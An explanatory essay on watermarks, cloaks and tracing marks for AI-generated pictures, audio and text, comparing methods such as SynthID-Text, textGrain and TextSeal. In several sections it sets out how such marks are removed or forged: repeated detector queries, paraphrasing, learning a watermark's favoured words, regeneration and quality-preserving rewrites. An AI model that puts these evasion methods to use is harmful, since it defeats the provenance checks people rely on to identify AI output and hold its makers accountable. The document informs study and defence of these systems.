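Researchers have shown for years that watermarks can be removed and forged. The University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation* describes how a team there destroyed watermarks in pictures and inserted fake ones. Since then, averaging and re-watermarking have made it possible to forge at least some watermarks with little expertise. For audio, anyone who can download a company's marking software could use it to mark a genuine recording.

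A forger may be able to make a genuine photograph look fake without breaking the watermarking system. If he has an AI editor make a trivial change to the photograph, the company that runs the editor may add a real watermark to the result. The detector then correctly identifies the file as processed by the company's AI, but viewers may conclude that the whole scene is fake.

A detector's false positive rate on ordinary photographs does not show how often it will flag photographs that someone has altered to trigger it. Google's tests of SynthID-O used ordinary unmarked photographs. Its rate on altered photographs could be anywhere up to 100%, which was the rate for Tree-Ring.

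Operators can make forgery harder by deriving the hidden message from a private key, so that a forger who copies the general pattern still lacks a valid message. They can also require that the picture match one in their log of generated pictures. But a real photograph edited with the operator's model would also be in the log and carry a valid message. To show that footage is genuine, its owner would do better to produce the original with the camera's signature, if it has one.

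### What public detectors give to users and attackers

A watermark helps the public only if people can check for it. In 2026, a SynthID check exposed a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The mark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it across several platforms.

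A forger can use the same check to test a picture before posting it, and try again to remove the mark if it is still there. Without a detector, he runs a considerable risk of posting a marked picture, since UnMarker reportedly left about a fifth of SynthID marks detectable. Google's detector also shows which segments of a video or audio file carry a mark, so he could see which parts still need work.

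An attacker who can check a picture repeatedly can work more systematically. He makes small changes, keeps those that bring the detector closer to a negative result, and repeats. A detector that reveals its score gives him more guidance than one that returns only yes or no. He can also run the search in the other direction to forge a mark on a genuine picture. Kassis and Hengartner designed UnMarker to work without feedback from a detector because companies were then restricting their detectors to employees and trusted organisations. They regarded watermarks as already vulnerable to anyone who could query a detector freely.

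Publishing the detector's code and weights would help attackers even more. They could compute which pixel changes affect the result, as cloaking software does with a surrogate model, and make unlimited attempts on their own computers. Gowal and colleagues expect marks to be particularly easy to remove in that case. They also warn that releasing one model can help attackers build a substitute for a related private one.

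Google keeps the model behind its public detector on its own servers, and its ban on automated bulk checks makes it harder to run a search that needs thousands of answers. But a forger with a single picture may need only two or three checks, which would look to Google just like a worried client's.

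## Watermarks in generated text

A generated paragraph has less room for a watermark than a picture, but an operator can still mark it because text generation is partly random. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a secret key influences the picks, each one still looks ordinary, but over a few hundred tokens they match the key more often than they would by chance.

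### The green-list method

The oldest well-known method for language models, from 2023, sorts words into green and red lists. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026) takes an example from an OpenAI report. After writing "The morning was", a model gives "warm" a probability of 30%, "cold" 25%, "mild" 15%, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" 10% each.

The software combines the key with the preceding token, "was", to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into the two lists. The same key and token always produce the same split. The software then raises the probability of every green word:

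p′ᵥ = pᵥ · exp(δ · gᵥ) / Σᵤ pᵤ · exp(δ · gᵤ)

Here pᵥ is the model's probability for word v, gᵥ is 1 if the word is green and 0 if it is red, and δ sets the strength of the mark. The sum over all words u makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If "warm", "calm" and "bright" are green, the green words together start with a probability of 50%. With δ = 0.85 this rises to 70%, so "warm" goes from 30% to 42% and "cold" falls from 25% to 15%. Readers don't notice the change, because any of the six words would have fitted.

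To check a text, the operator recreates the list for each token and counts the green ones. It needs the key and the text, but not the model. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and G of the text's n tokens are green, the test computes

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, about 100 should be green by chance. If 140 are, z = 40 / √50 ≈ 5.66, which an unmarked text would reach less than once in 100 million times. Detectors usually count each repeated phrase only once, so that it does not distort the result.

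### Why predictable text carries little signal

The method depends on the model having more than one likely next token. Suppose it is writing out a calculation and gives the right digit a probability of 99% and a wrong digit 1%, with the two on opposite lists. At the same strength as before, the wrong digit's probability rises to 2.3% when it is green and falls to 0.4% when it is red. Averaged over both cases, the chosen digit is green 50.9% of the time. A text made entirely of such choices would need more than 90,000 tokens to reach the z of 5.66 that 200 tokens reached above.

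Researchers measure the available choice by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The six words after "The morning was" have an entropy of 2.43 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for the two digits. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that code has the same problem as mathematics. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues tested eight text watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy and found that the methods struggled to perform consistently across them.

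A stronger mark would help, but it would also cause more errors. In the example, marking raises the average chance of the wrong digit from 1% to about 1.4%, an increase of over a third.

### Marks that leave the average unchanged

A distortion-free watermark avoids this problem because, averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it. In an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's report, gives the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average is still 50%. The green-list method does not preserve these average probabilities, as the wrong digit shows.

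Google's SynthID-Text, which marks the output of Gemini, meets it with a tournament. The software draws several candidates for the next token at random from the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every word a value of 0 or 1. The candidates then meet in pairs. A word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and a random draw settles ties. The winners go on to another layer, where the key gives every word a new value, until one candidate remains. A tournament with 30 layers would need about a billion candidates, so in practice the software calculates the effect of each layer directly:

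p′ᵥ = pᵥ · (1 + gᵥ − q)

Here gᵥ is the word's value in that layer, and q is the total probability of all words with a 1. If q is 0.5, a word with a 1 becomes 1.5 times as likely and a word with a 0 becomes half as likely. Over all keys, gᵥ and q both average 0.5, so the word's probability averages pᵥ. To detect the mark, the operator recomputes the values of the text's words and averages them over all layers. The average should be close to 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

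Another method, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described publicly in 2023 while he was a visiting researcher at OpenAI, replaces the random draw altogether. The key and the preceding tokens give every word v a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the largest value of

Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

Over all keys, the method chooses each word with probability pᵥ, so it tends to choose likely words. The signal is strong because the chosen words tend to have high values of R. But an operator uses a fixed key, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, and a user who asks for three different drafts gets three identical ones.

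Meta's TextSeal restores some variety by choosing at random between two keys for each token. The detector has no record of which key produced a token, so it computes the score −ln(1 − R) under both keys and averages the two. In unmarked text this score averages 1. Averaging weakens the signal, because only one of the two scores can contain it. If the keys are used equally often, the signal halves while the noise falls only by a factor of √2. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss by merging the numbers from both keys before picking the token, and gets variety by mixing in fresh random numbers.

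### How textGrain limits the mark

OpenAI's textGrain deals with the same conflict. Detection is easiest when the key decides every word, but then repeated answers are identical. The operator therefore sets an entropy budget β, the largest share of the model's entropy that the key may use up on average. At β = 0, the software samples normally and leaves no mark.

In 机器之心's worked example, the software uses the key to sort the six words at random into three blocks: "warm" and "calm" with a total probability of 40%, "cold" and "sunny" with 35%, and "mild" and "bright" with 25%. It then makes a table with a row for each block and several equally likely columns, and uses the key to give each cell a random number. It puts as much probability as possible in the cells with the lowest numbers, while keeping each block's original total. The key also determines which column the software uses, and here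 that column gives the three blocks probabilities of 4%, 69% and 27%. The software draws a block at random with those probabilities, then a word from that block, without changing the relative probabilities of the words within it.

In this column, "cold" rises from 25% to about 49%, while "warm" drops from 30% to 3%. Other columns favour "warm", so the average probabilities stay the same. The entropy falls from 2.43 to 1.96 bits, so the key removes about a fifth of the uncertainty in the model's choice of word. The budget applies to the average over keys, so the reduction for a particular word can be larger or smaller.

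The detector rebuilds the blocks and costs from the key, looks up each word's cost, and adds up scores that are higher for lower costs. Sander and colleagues show that no distortion-free mark can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. A method can use the entropy more efficiently, but it cannot get a strong signal from a calculation in which each digit has 0.08 bits of entropy.

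The marks seem to do little harm to the text. In OpenAI's tests, its Astra model scored 94.4% with the mark and 93.9% without it on difficult science questions, and 53.9% with it and 56.1% without it on tasks in a computer terminal. OpenAI found no significant difference. For the original TextSeal, Sander and colleagues collected 6,000 comparisons by human judges in five languages and also found no perceptible loss of quality.

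### Which method detects most

In their later paper, Sander and colleagues adjusted several watermarks so that each left answers equally varied, then measured how many 200-token answers they could detect with each at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them together and replaces those it rejects, which can break the link with the key.

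| Watermark | Detected, normal generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

No method clearly leads in the first column, since the margins of error for the top three are two to four points. The second column matters more to an operator that wants to keep costs low. OpenAI's own procedure for speculative decoding raised textGrain's rate to 84%, but the large model then accepted fewer drafts and produced about 5% fewer tokens per round.

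Meta's researchers ran this comparison, and their own method came first. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, reports detecting the company's own watermark in 91% to 95% of 256-token answers at the same false positive rate, a higher share than for SynthID-Text, textGrain or TextSeal2. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, but gives no figures for them. The disagreement matters little to someone checking a text, because all these methods work well on a few hundred tokens of unedited prose, and editing affects detection much more than the choice of method does.

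### Who marks text, and who can check it

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. To comply with EU law, it planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union over the following weeks, on all plans. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, companies anywhere that use selected OpenAI models through the API can switch the watermark on, but it is off by default.

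Only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves can use its watermark detector. The detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, but does not identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI does not offer the detector on the public web because it can miss watermarks and produce false positives. Li adds that attackers could use it to check whether they had removed a watermark.

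Anthropic announced watermarks for text from its Claude models in August 2026. The watermarks build on SynthID-Text, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) reports that by November, Claude was marking much of its text but most people could not test for the mark. Each company uses its own keys, so one company's detector cannot find another's marks. The illustrator's client can upload a suspicious picture to a public detector that covers four companies, but has no similar way to check a suspicious email.

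A positive result can also mislead, as with retouched drawings. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a person's own writing may carry the mark even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Translation is probably the greater risk because it gives the model many choices of wording. A model that copies most sentences exactly while proofreading has few such choices, so the mark should be weak in long unchanged passages.

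### Editing and paraphrasing

Replacing a token removes the evidence from both that token and the next, because the detector uses each token to work out the green list for the one after it. In the green-list example, if someone replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random, a token keeps its bias only if neither it nor the token before it was replaced. The probability of that is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so the expected excess of green tokens falls from 40 to 22.5, and the expected z falls from 5.66 to about 3.2. About one unmarked text in 1,400 would score that high, so the result is still good evidence, but far weaker.

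OpenAI's published figures for textGrain show how detection varies with a passage's length, subject and editing. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. In a test of editing, the detector found the mark in about 92% of unedited 400-token passages, but in 66% after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms and 17% after it replaced 25%.

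If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these three rates correspond to an expected z of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. Lighter editing therefore left about 73% of the signal, and heavier editing about 37%. This is roughly what would happen if each token's score depended on that token and the two or three before it, since 0.9³ is 73%, and 0.75³ and 0.75⁴ are 42% and 32%. Real synonym replacements aren't randomly placed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the rate fell to 17% mainly because replacing a word also disrupts the scores of the words after it.

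Paraphrasing breaks far more of these links because it changes most of the words, their order and their neighbours. If half the tokens remain at random and each score depends on four of them, only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the signal remains. Translation replaces all the tokens. Neither method requires the copier to know that a mark exists or to use a special tool. Text paraphrased with another company's assistant may acquire that company's mark instead.

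textGrain may also be inherently harder to detect after editing than Aaronson's method. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied texts of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) keep their link to the key, and the probability that the next word is not the likeliest one shrinks as n^(−q). As texts get longer, detection of textGrain becomes reliable only if p + q < 1/2, whereas Aaronson's method requires only 2p + q < 1. With q = 0.4 and 10,000 tokens, that corresponds to about 40% of tokens keeping their link for textGrain and 6% for the older method. These numbers are only illustrative, because the proof concerns the limit of very long texts and ignores constant factors. The gap also disappears at q = 0, where the model keeps plenty of choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the weakness to the fixed number of columns in textGrain's table,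 so OpenAI could reduce it without giving up the entropy budget.

Someone can also hide marked text by surrounding it with unmarked text. If the 200 tokens from the example sit in a document of 2,000, the excess of 40 green tokens is measured against the random variation of the whole document, and z drops to 40 / √500 ≈ 1.8. TextSeal's detector looks for marked stretches within the document instead of relying on a single total. It still detected the mark with confidence when marked text made up only a tenth of a document. This would help a publisher find a marked paragraph pasted into an otherwise original essay, but not one that someone had thoroughly reworded.

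### Adding layers to SynthID-Text

The layer-inflation attack exploits the way a simple SynthID-Text detector averages its scores. Each layer of the tournament uses up some of the model's entropy. Once the earlier layers have almost decided the word, the remaining candidates are nearly all the same, so a further layer can no longer affect the choice, and its values are as random as those in unmarked text.

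Suppose the first 30 layers contain all of the signal and somebody increases the number of layers to 120. The average excess falls to a quarter, but the random variation in the average only halves, so z falls by half, for example from 5.66 to 2.83. Adding more layers lowers z further without changing the finished text.

The attack works only if the attacker controls how the model generates text and the detector includes the added layers in its average. An ordinary Gemini user can do neither, and someone who runs the model themselves could switch the watermark off. The attack is more important as a warning to operators, who might add layers to strengthen the watermark. A detector largely avoids the problem if it gives more weight to the early layers, which contain most of the signal.

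### Forging a text watermark

A forger who learns which words a company's watermark makes more likely can make a text look as if that company's model wrote it. He collects many answers from the marked model and compares them with ordinary text. In the green-list example, "sunny" should follow "The morning was" about 100 times in 1,000 answers without a mark. With the mark, it would follow about 140 times if it is green and 60 times if it is red, while chance alone would typically change the count by only about 10. Once the forger knows which words are more likely after enough common words, he can write a text that favors them, without recovering the key. He could also remove a mark by avoiding those words.

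A distortion-free mark can have the same weakness. Its preferences cancel out only over many keys, so an operator that always uses one key shows the same preferences every time. Mistral's method picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. The company did this to make answers more varied, but it should also make the pattern harder for a forger to learn.

Another defence against forgery is to make the preferences depend on more of the preceding text. A forger can find many phrases containing "was", but few sequences of four tokens recur often enough to study. However, this makes the mark less resistant to editing. If a quarter of the words are replaced, 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the bias remains when the preferences depend on four preceding tokens, compared with 56% when they depend on one.

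Public detection also makes a watermark easier to forge, because anyone with the key can calculate the preferred words directly. Sander and colleagues suggest publishing one of TextSeal2's two keys and keeping the other secret. The public could then run a weaker test, and Meta could use the private key to identify text that someone had written to match the public key. The private check would be essential for a high-stakes accusation, such as a claim that a politician's speech came from a chatbot.

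### The case for a fragile mark

Li describes textGrain as useful mainly against people who copy and paste AI text without changing it. Careful forgers would change the text, but many people who pass off generated text aren't careful. Suppose a publisher with access to the detector receives 1,000 stories of about 400 tokens each, including 200 from marked models. The senders left 100 of those 200 unedited and replaced a quarter of the words in the other 100. At roughly the rates OpenAI reports, the detector would flag about 95 of the unedited stories, 17 of the edited ones and 8 of the 800 unmarked ones. About 93% of the flagged stories would come from marked models, though the detector would miss most of the edited ones.

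Checking for the mark would save the publisher a lot of reading, provided it responds to a positive result by asking the writer about the story. If it rejected those stories outright, eight innocent writers would lose their chance of publication, and so might writers who only used a model to translate their work. The remaining 880 stories would still include 88 from models that add the mark, and any number from models that don't.

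## What happens to each strategy as generative models improve

Better image models produce more convincing imitations, and people can also use them to redraw a protected picture without its protection. This could weaken cloaks, tracing marks and watermarks. Researchers usually test only one of these at a time, with an attack designed for it, which makes it hard to compare how quickly each is becoming less effective. In February 2026, Pleimling and colleagues tested all three with the same general method.

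### One method against both strategies

The researchers gave protected pictures to ordinary image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a written instruction, and asked for cleaner versions. They used four open models and, for some pictures, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025. They did not train the models on any of the protections.

The cloak in the main tests was UnGANable, which protects photographs of faces against deepfakes from a GAN, an older type of image generator. To alter a real person's face, a forger first searches for the list of numbers that makes the GAN draw that face. UnGANable makes this search find the wrong numbers, so the GAN draws someone else. The researchers also tested the tracing mark SIREN, the PRC watermark and VINE, a watermark added to finished pictures. VINE's mark is in the gradual variations across a picture because regeneration mainly disturbs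 fine detail.

The table gives the results for the open model that, in the researchers' view, best combined removal with picture quality.

| Protection | What the rate measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable (cloak) | The GAN's face matches the real person | 0% | 77.8% |
| SIREN (tracing mark) | The test traces a model to marked pictures | 100% | 1.6% |
| PRC (watermark) | The detector finds the mark | 100% | 25.8% |
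| VINE (watermark) | The detector finds the mark | 100% | 87.8% |

The VINE watermark seemed to hold up much better until the researchers cropped 0.7% of each picture and enlarged the rest to the original size. Detection then fell to 6.6% because the mark sat mainly along the edges. The researchers consider watermarks made of broad, low-frequency patterns promising, and one without this flaw might survive.

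The result for UnGANable was 0% because the researchers excluded every face on which the cloak had failed. The published percentages are consistent with a test group of 234 of the original 500 faces, so the cloak may have failed on more than half of the 500 before anyone tried to remove it. Ordinary blurring also raised the match rate to 63.3%, only 14.5 percentage points less than the generative model did.

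The other rates depend on very strict thresholds. The researchers set the PRC detector to flag at most one unmarked picture in 100,000, and they counted SIREN as successful only at a significance level of 10⁻⁹. With looser thresholds, they would probably have detected more marks. An illustrator who only wants a good reason to question a company could accept a weaker result than one who plans to sue it.

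### Whether more capable models remove more

The researchers conclude that larger and more advanced models are better at removing protections. The table lists the four open models by size. The first produces the poorest pictures, and the last two produce the best.

| Model size (parameters) | UnGANable matches | PRC detected | VINE detected | SIREN traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 63.3% | 87.8% | 98.6% | 14.7% |
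| 6.6 billion | 63.7% | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 2 billion | 77.8% | 26.2% | 81.7% | 0.1% |
| 12 billion | 76.1% | 25.8% | 87.8% | 1.6% |

The smallest model was the least effective in every test, but the 6.6-billion-parameter model removed all three marks better than the two stronger models, partly because it changed the pictures more. Its mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the 12-billion-parameter model in the PRC test and 4.8 times in the SIREN test. When the researchers let the 12-billion-parameter model make larger changes, PRC detection fell to 0.2% and SIREN's success to zero. It then removed PRC almost as well as the 6.6-billion-parameter model and SIREN equally well, while keeping the pictures closer to the originals. The researchers did not publish the same comparison for VINE.

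OpenAI's model had mixed results. After the researchers ran it on the 100 pictures in which the PRC mark had best survived the 12-billion-parameter model, the detector found the mark in only one. But on faces, OpenAI's model raised the match rate only from 77.8% to 78.6%, a difference of about two people. Without cropping, it left 68% of Tree-Ring marks detectable, compared with 79% for the 12-billion-parameter model.

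A strong model can even improve a copier's starting material. Pleimling and colleagues cloaked photographs of cats with Mist, cleaned them in several ways and used them to teach an image model what the cats looked like. In more than 80% of comparisons, people found the new pictures more convincing as cats when OpenAI's model had cleaned the photographs than when the photographs had never been cloaked. The test covered only 20 pairs of pictures, and cats are an easy subject. OpenAI's model also tends to change small details, which matters little for a generic cat but could matter to someone copying an illustrator's brushwork.

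The researchers chose the best of eight instructions for each protection and adjusted the strength of the cleaning while watching the results. A forger without access to the detector could not do that. In the UnGANable test, the match rate ranged from 64% to 78% depending on the instruction. The study covers only pictures, so it is not evidence of how quickly protections for voices or writing are becoming less effective.

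### Trying to design around the attack

Pleimling and colleagues then tried to make protections that could survive their own attack. They took 17 faces on which the attack had succeeded and recomputed the UnGANable cloak, running a cleaning model after every step of the search so that later steps could adapt to it. Only three of the new cloaks survived, and the search stopped improving after four steps.

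The researchers also retrained SIREN's networks with a cleaning model in the training loop. Detection fell from 99% to zero, but their detector had been trained on ordinary SIREN marks, not the new ones, which could explain some of the drop. But the retraining itself also went badly, and the networks learned to make the mark less visible instead of easier to detect.

These attempts suggest that a defender can't simply insert a cleaning model into an existing tool. They are much weaker evidence against methods designed from the start to disrupt the cleaning, such as AntiPure. The defender in these attempts also knew which cleaning model the attacker would use, which she would not know in practice.

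### The proof that regeneration removes faint marks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, explain why one method can work against so many marks. In their version of regeneration, the attacker adds the noise to an embedding of the picture before a model rebuilds it. They prove that any detector must then miss at least this share of marked pictures:

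Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − L·Δ/σ)

Here ε is the detector's false positive rate, and Δ is the distance between the marked and unmarked pictures. L measures how much of that distance remains in the embedding, σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If L·Δ/σ = 1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 9% of marked pictures. If the ratio is 3, the limit is 75%.

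The noise destroys the mark's information, and the model that rebuilds the picture cannot restore it, however cleverly the mark or the detector was designed. The same is true of a cloak, because a copier's model also has only the rebuilt picture to work from.

The researchers prove that if a model can rebuild an unmarked picture well from a noisy version, it can do nearly as well with a marked one. An attacker with a more capable model can therefore add more noise before the rebuilt picture looks wrong, and so remove stronger marks.

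The full guarantee requires a lot of noise, because σ applies to each number separately, whereas Δ is the total change across the picture. In a 512 by 512 colour picture, a watermark that changes pixel values by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives Δ = 0.01 × √786,432 ≈ 8.9. Noise of that strength on every pixel would leave nothing to rebuild. An embedding that discards most of the mark reduces L and so the noise needed, but the proof does not guarantee that an embedding will do this.

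In practice, much less noise is enough, because real detectors do not have the unmarked original to compare with. The researchers removed three of four watermarks more than 99% of the time while keeping the picture quality good. The fourth, StegaStamp, survived until they added a lot of noise. It changes pixel values about four times as much as the others, which makes it harder to remove but visibly blurs the picture.

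The proof does not cover marks that change what a picture shows, because such a mark can alter many pixels by large amounts without looking out of place. For this reason, the researchers recommended Tree-Ring as an alternative in 2023. Later attacks removed that mark too, but with methods other than the one in the proof.

### Finding another answer of the same quality

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, make a broader argument that applies to text as well as pictures. They point out that someone who wants to remove a mark often doesn't need to keep the marked content exactly as it is. A student with a watermarked essay, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

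The attacker uses a weak model to replace a few words, then has a judge, which can be another model, check whether the essay is still as good. If it is, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise tries a different one. After enough changes, the essay is still good but differs so much from the original that it no longer depends on the secret key. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than an unmarked essay.

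The attack requires a reliable judge of quality. Small changes must also preserve quality often enough, and a chain of them must be able to reach most of the other good answers in a reasonable time. A prompt with only one correct answer would stop the attacker, but that answer couldn't be watermarked either, because watermarking relies on choosing among several acceptable answers.

In tests on three text watermarks, the attack lowered the average detection scores from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations to between 0.7 and 1.6, which is too low to count as evidence of a watermark. When another model compared the successfully altered texts with the originals, it rated the originals only slightly higher.

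The researchers expect progress in AI to favour the attacker. Better models can judge quality more accurately, and in pictures and sound as well as text. They can also follow more detailed requests. If a user adds so many arbitrary conditions that only one good answer meets them all, a model that follows them must give that answer and cannot hide a mark in its choice of output. The researchers offer this as a thought experiment, and the models of 2023 could not follow such requests.

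*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions on newer models and found that the attack worked much less well than the theory suggests. The researchers started with two different answers to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times, and asked a model which answer the result came from. The model was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest, which shows that the altered texts stayed much closer to the originals than the proof requires.

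The judges were unreliable too. When compared with people's judgments of whether an altered text was still as good, the best judge had an F1 score of 77% (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). The attack removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, and this fell to 10% after people rejected lower-quality texts.

This is good evidence that the attack was impractical with the models of the time, but it doesn't refute the theorem. A text can keep traces of its origin, such as its examples or the order of its arguments, after losing the pattern of words that a detector looks for. Better judges would also reduce the problem that lowered the success rate most. Even then, the attack would suit a student better than someone who wants to pass off a particular generated picture or repeat a particular false statement, because it preserves quality but lets the meaning change.

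### A limit that better models do not change

Francati and colleagues study how much alteration any mark can survive. Suppose the mark is a sequence of symbols, with q possible values for each. An attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. By luck, a share 1/q of the symbols stays the same, so the attacker changes a share of

1 − 1/q

on average. The sequence is now completely random. If the detector still recognised it as marked, it would also have to recognise other random sequences, and its false positive rate would be enormous. For signs, which have two possible values, the limit is half. The researchers also construct a code that works at any rate of random change below the limit, so designers cannot hope to raise the limit but can get close to it.

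In their tests on the PRC watermark, the software misread about 10% of the signs even in an unedited picture. Noise, blur and colour changes raised this to at most 26%, and severe JPEG compression raised it to 32%, well below the half that cropping and resizing flip.

This limit is the same for weak and strong attackers. Better generative models affect only how close an attacker can get to it without spoiling the picture. The limit is less of a threat to marks that store their symbols in the meaning of a picture, because an edit that preserves the scene should leave most of those symbols unchanged.

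### Marks carried by what a picture shows

*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) introduced a mark of this kind. The generator makes several pictures from the same prompt. An encoder gives each picture a code that depends on its content and composition, and the software uses a secret key to choose which picture the user receives. The software doesn't alter the chosen picture. The mark is a slight bias in the selection towards certain kinds of scene.

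A mark carried by the details a model adds to a scene survives regeneration if the scene stays the same. A forger doesn't know which details came from the prompt and which the model added, so he can't safely change only the added ones. The operator doesn't need access to the generator's internals, so it can keep using the same method when it moves to a new model.

However, a single picture contains very little evidence of the mark. If the generator chooses among N ordinary pictures, each with a probability f of triggering the detector, the chance that at least one does is at most N × f. With 32 pictures and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can therefore catch no more than 3.2% of single marked pictures. Combining evidence from several pictures improves detection. In the researchers' tests with 32 candidates, the AUC was 0.920 for one picture and 1.000 for ten.

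This would help a platform investigate an account that posts many generated pictures, but it wouldn't help a client who has one suspicious drawing. It also multiplies the computation needed for generation, and it requires prompts that leave the model some freedom. If users write more detailed prompts and models follow them more closely, the pictures will vary less, which leaves less room for the mark.

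### An old weakness and new targets

Cloaks rely on a known weakness of neural networks, which can be misled by small, carefully chosen changes to their input. Researchers have known about this weakness for more than a decade, and *DeFake*, a proposal for a voice cloak on the website of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that developers can't patch it as they would an ordinary software bug. Particular cloaks may fail, but defenders can design new ones on the same principle. The proposal adds that filtering strong enough to remove a cloak also leaves the recording too damaged to be useful for cloning.

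The newest image editors still have the weakness. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, cloaked pictures against two open editors that can place a person from a single photograph in an entirely new scene. These editors use attention, a set of weights that determines how much each part of the new picture draws on each part of the photograph. When the editor draws the illustrator's left eye, for example, most of the weight should fall on her left eye in the photograph. VETO searches for a small change that maximises

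H = −Σ A · log A

where A stands for each of the attention weights between the photograph and the new picture, in both directions. If the weights on four parts of the photograph are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, their entropy is 0.24 bits. If they are all 25%, it is 2 bits, and the editor can no longer tell which part to copy.

The researchers tested VETO on 300 editing tasks, and people judged the results. On FLUX.2, an editor with 32 billion parameters, changes of at most 4/255 reduced the success rate from 89% to 0.7% for edits within the original scene and from 89% to 7.3% for new scenes. PhotoGuard's encoder version, which targets a much older component, reduced the rates to 11.3% and 7.3% when recomputed for FLUX.2, but its changes were more visible. On the other editor, VETO needed changes of up to 12/255, and 12.7% of edits within the original scene still succeeded.

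These results, along with DiE-VL's success against vision-language models, support *DeFake*'s claim that new models remain vulnerable. But they do not show that a cloak the illustrator applies today will work on whatever model a copier chooses later. Grebe and colleagues computed VETO with full access to each editor. VETO also worked on fine-tuned and compressed versions of the same editor, which is useful because people often share such versions, and a downloaded editor does not change. The cloak may have no effect on an unrelated editor, or that editor may even remove it, as *Purify Once* found with older cloaks.

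The argument about filtering has held up less well. It fits the two removal techniques tested in *DeFake*, but regeneration later removed most of AntiFake's protection while leaving the speech good enough to clone. A permanent weakness in neural networks helps whoever can choose a change after seeing the other side's model, but the person who publishes a cloaked file has to choose first.

### Repairing a protection after it fails

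When someone finds a way to remove a watermark, a generator's operator can change the scheme, and all the generator's later outputs will carry the new mark. An illustrator can also use a better cloak, but only on new releases. Neither can recall the copies others have saved.

Old copies are a greater problem for the illustrator than for the operator. If someone removes the watermark from an old generated picture, they can misuse that picture, but the operator's newer outputs stay protected. Removing the cloak from one old photograph of the illustrator lets them put her face in any scene, however well her later photographs are cloaked.

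The operator can sometimes improve detection for old files. For example, it could update a PRC detector to try different positions and sizes, which might recover some marks after cropping. A cloak has no detector to update, and once a copier has the cloaked file, the illustrator cannot change how the copier's model processes it.

Tracing marks fall between the two. If a company trained a model on marked drawings before a removal method existed, the model has already learned the mark, and the illustrator can still test for it. But someone who trains a model later can remove the mark from the drawings first, and a company under suspicion could retrain its model on cleaned copies.

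Operators lose much of their advantage when they release a model for download. Stable Signature builds its mark into the model's weights. An operator can release a new version with a stronger mark, but people can keep using the old version. If a removal method works on the old mark, it will work on every picture they make with that version.

A watermark can also remain useful after experts have learned to remove it, because most people do not try. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that determined attackers can weaken invisible watermarks, but that the marks survive standard editorial processing. They could stop surviving it if photo apps and platforms start to regenerate pictures automatically to improve them. Operators could test their marks on those apps and adapt future outputs, but pictures already in circulation could lose their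 marks without anyone intending it.

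## Whose cooperation each strategy needs, and which harms it prevents

An illustrator can cloak her own work without asking anyone, but even a cloak that nobody could remove would protect only the files that carry it, and she has no control over what other people post. A company can watermark everything its generator makes, but she cannot force it to. Even a perfect watermark would identify only pictures from generators that add it, and it would help her only if a platform or a viewer looked for it.

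### Files the illustrator does not control

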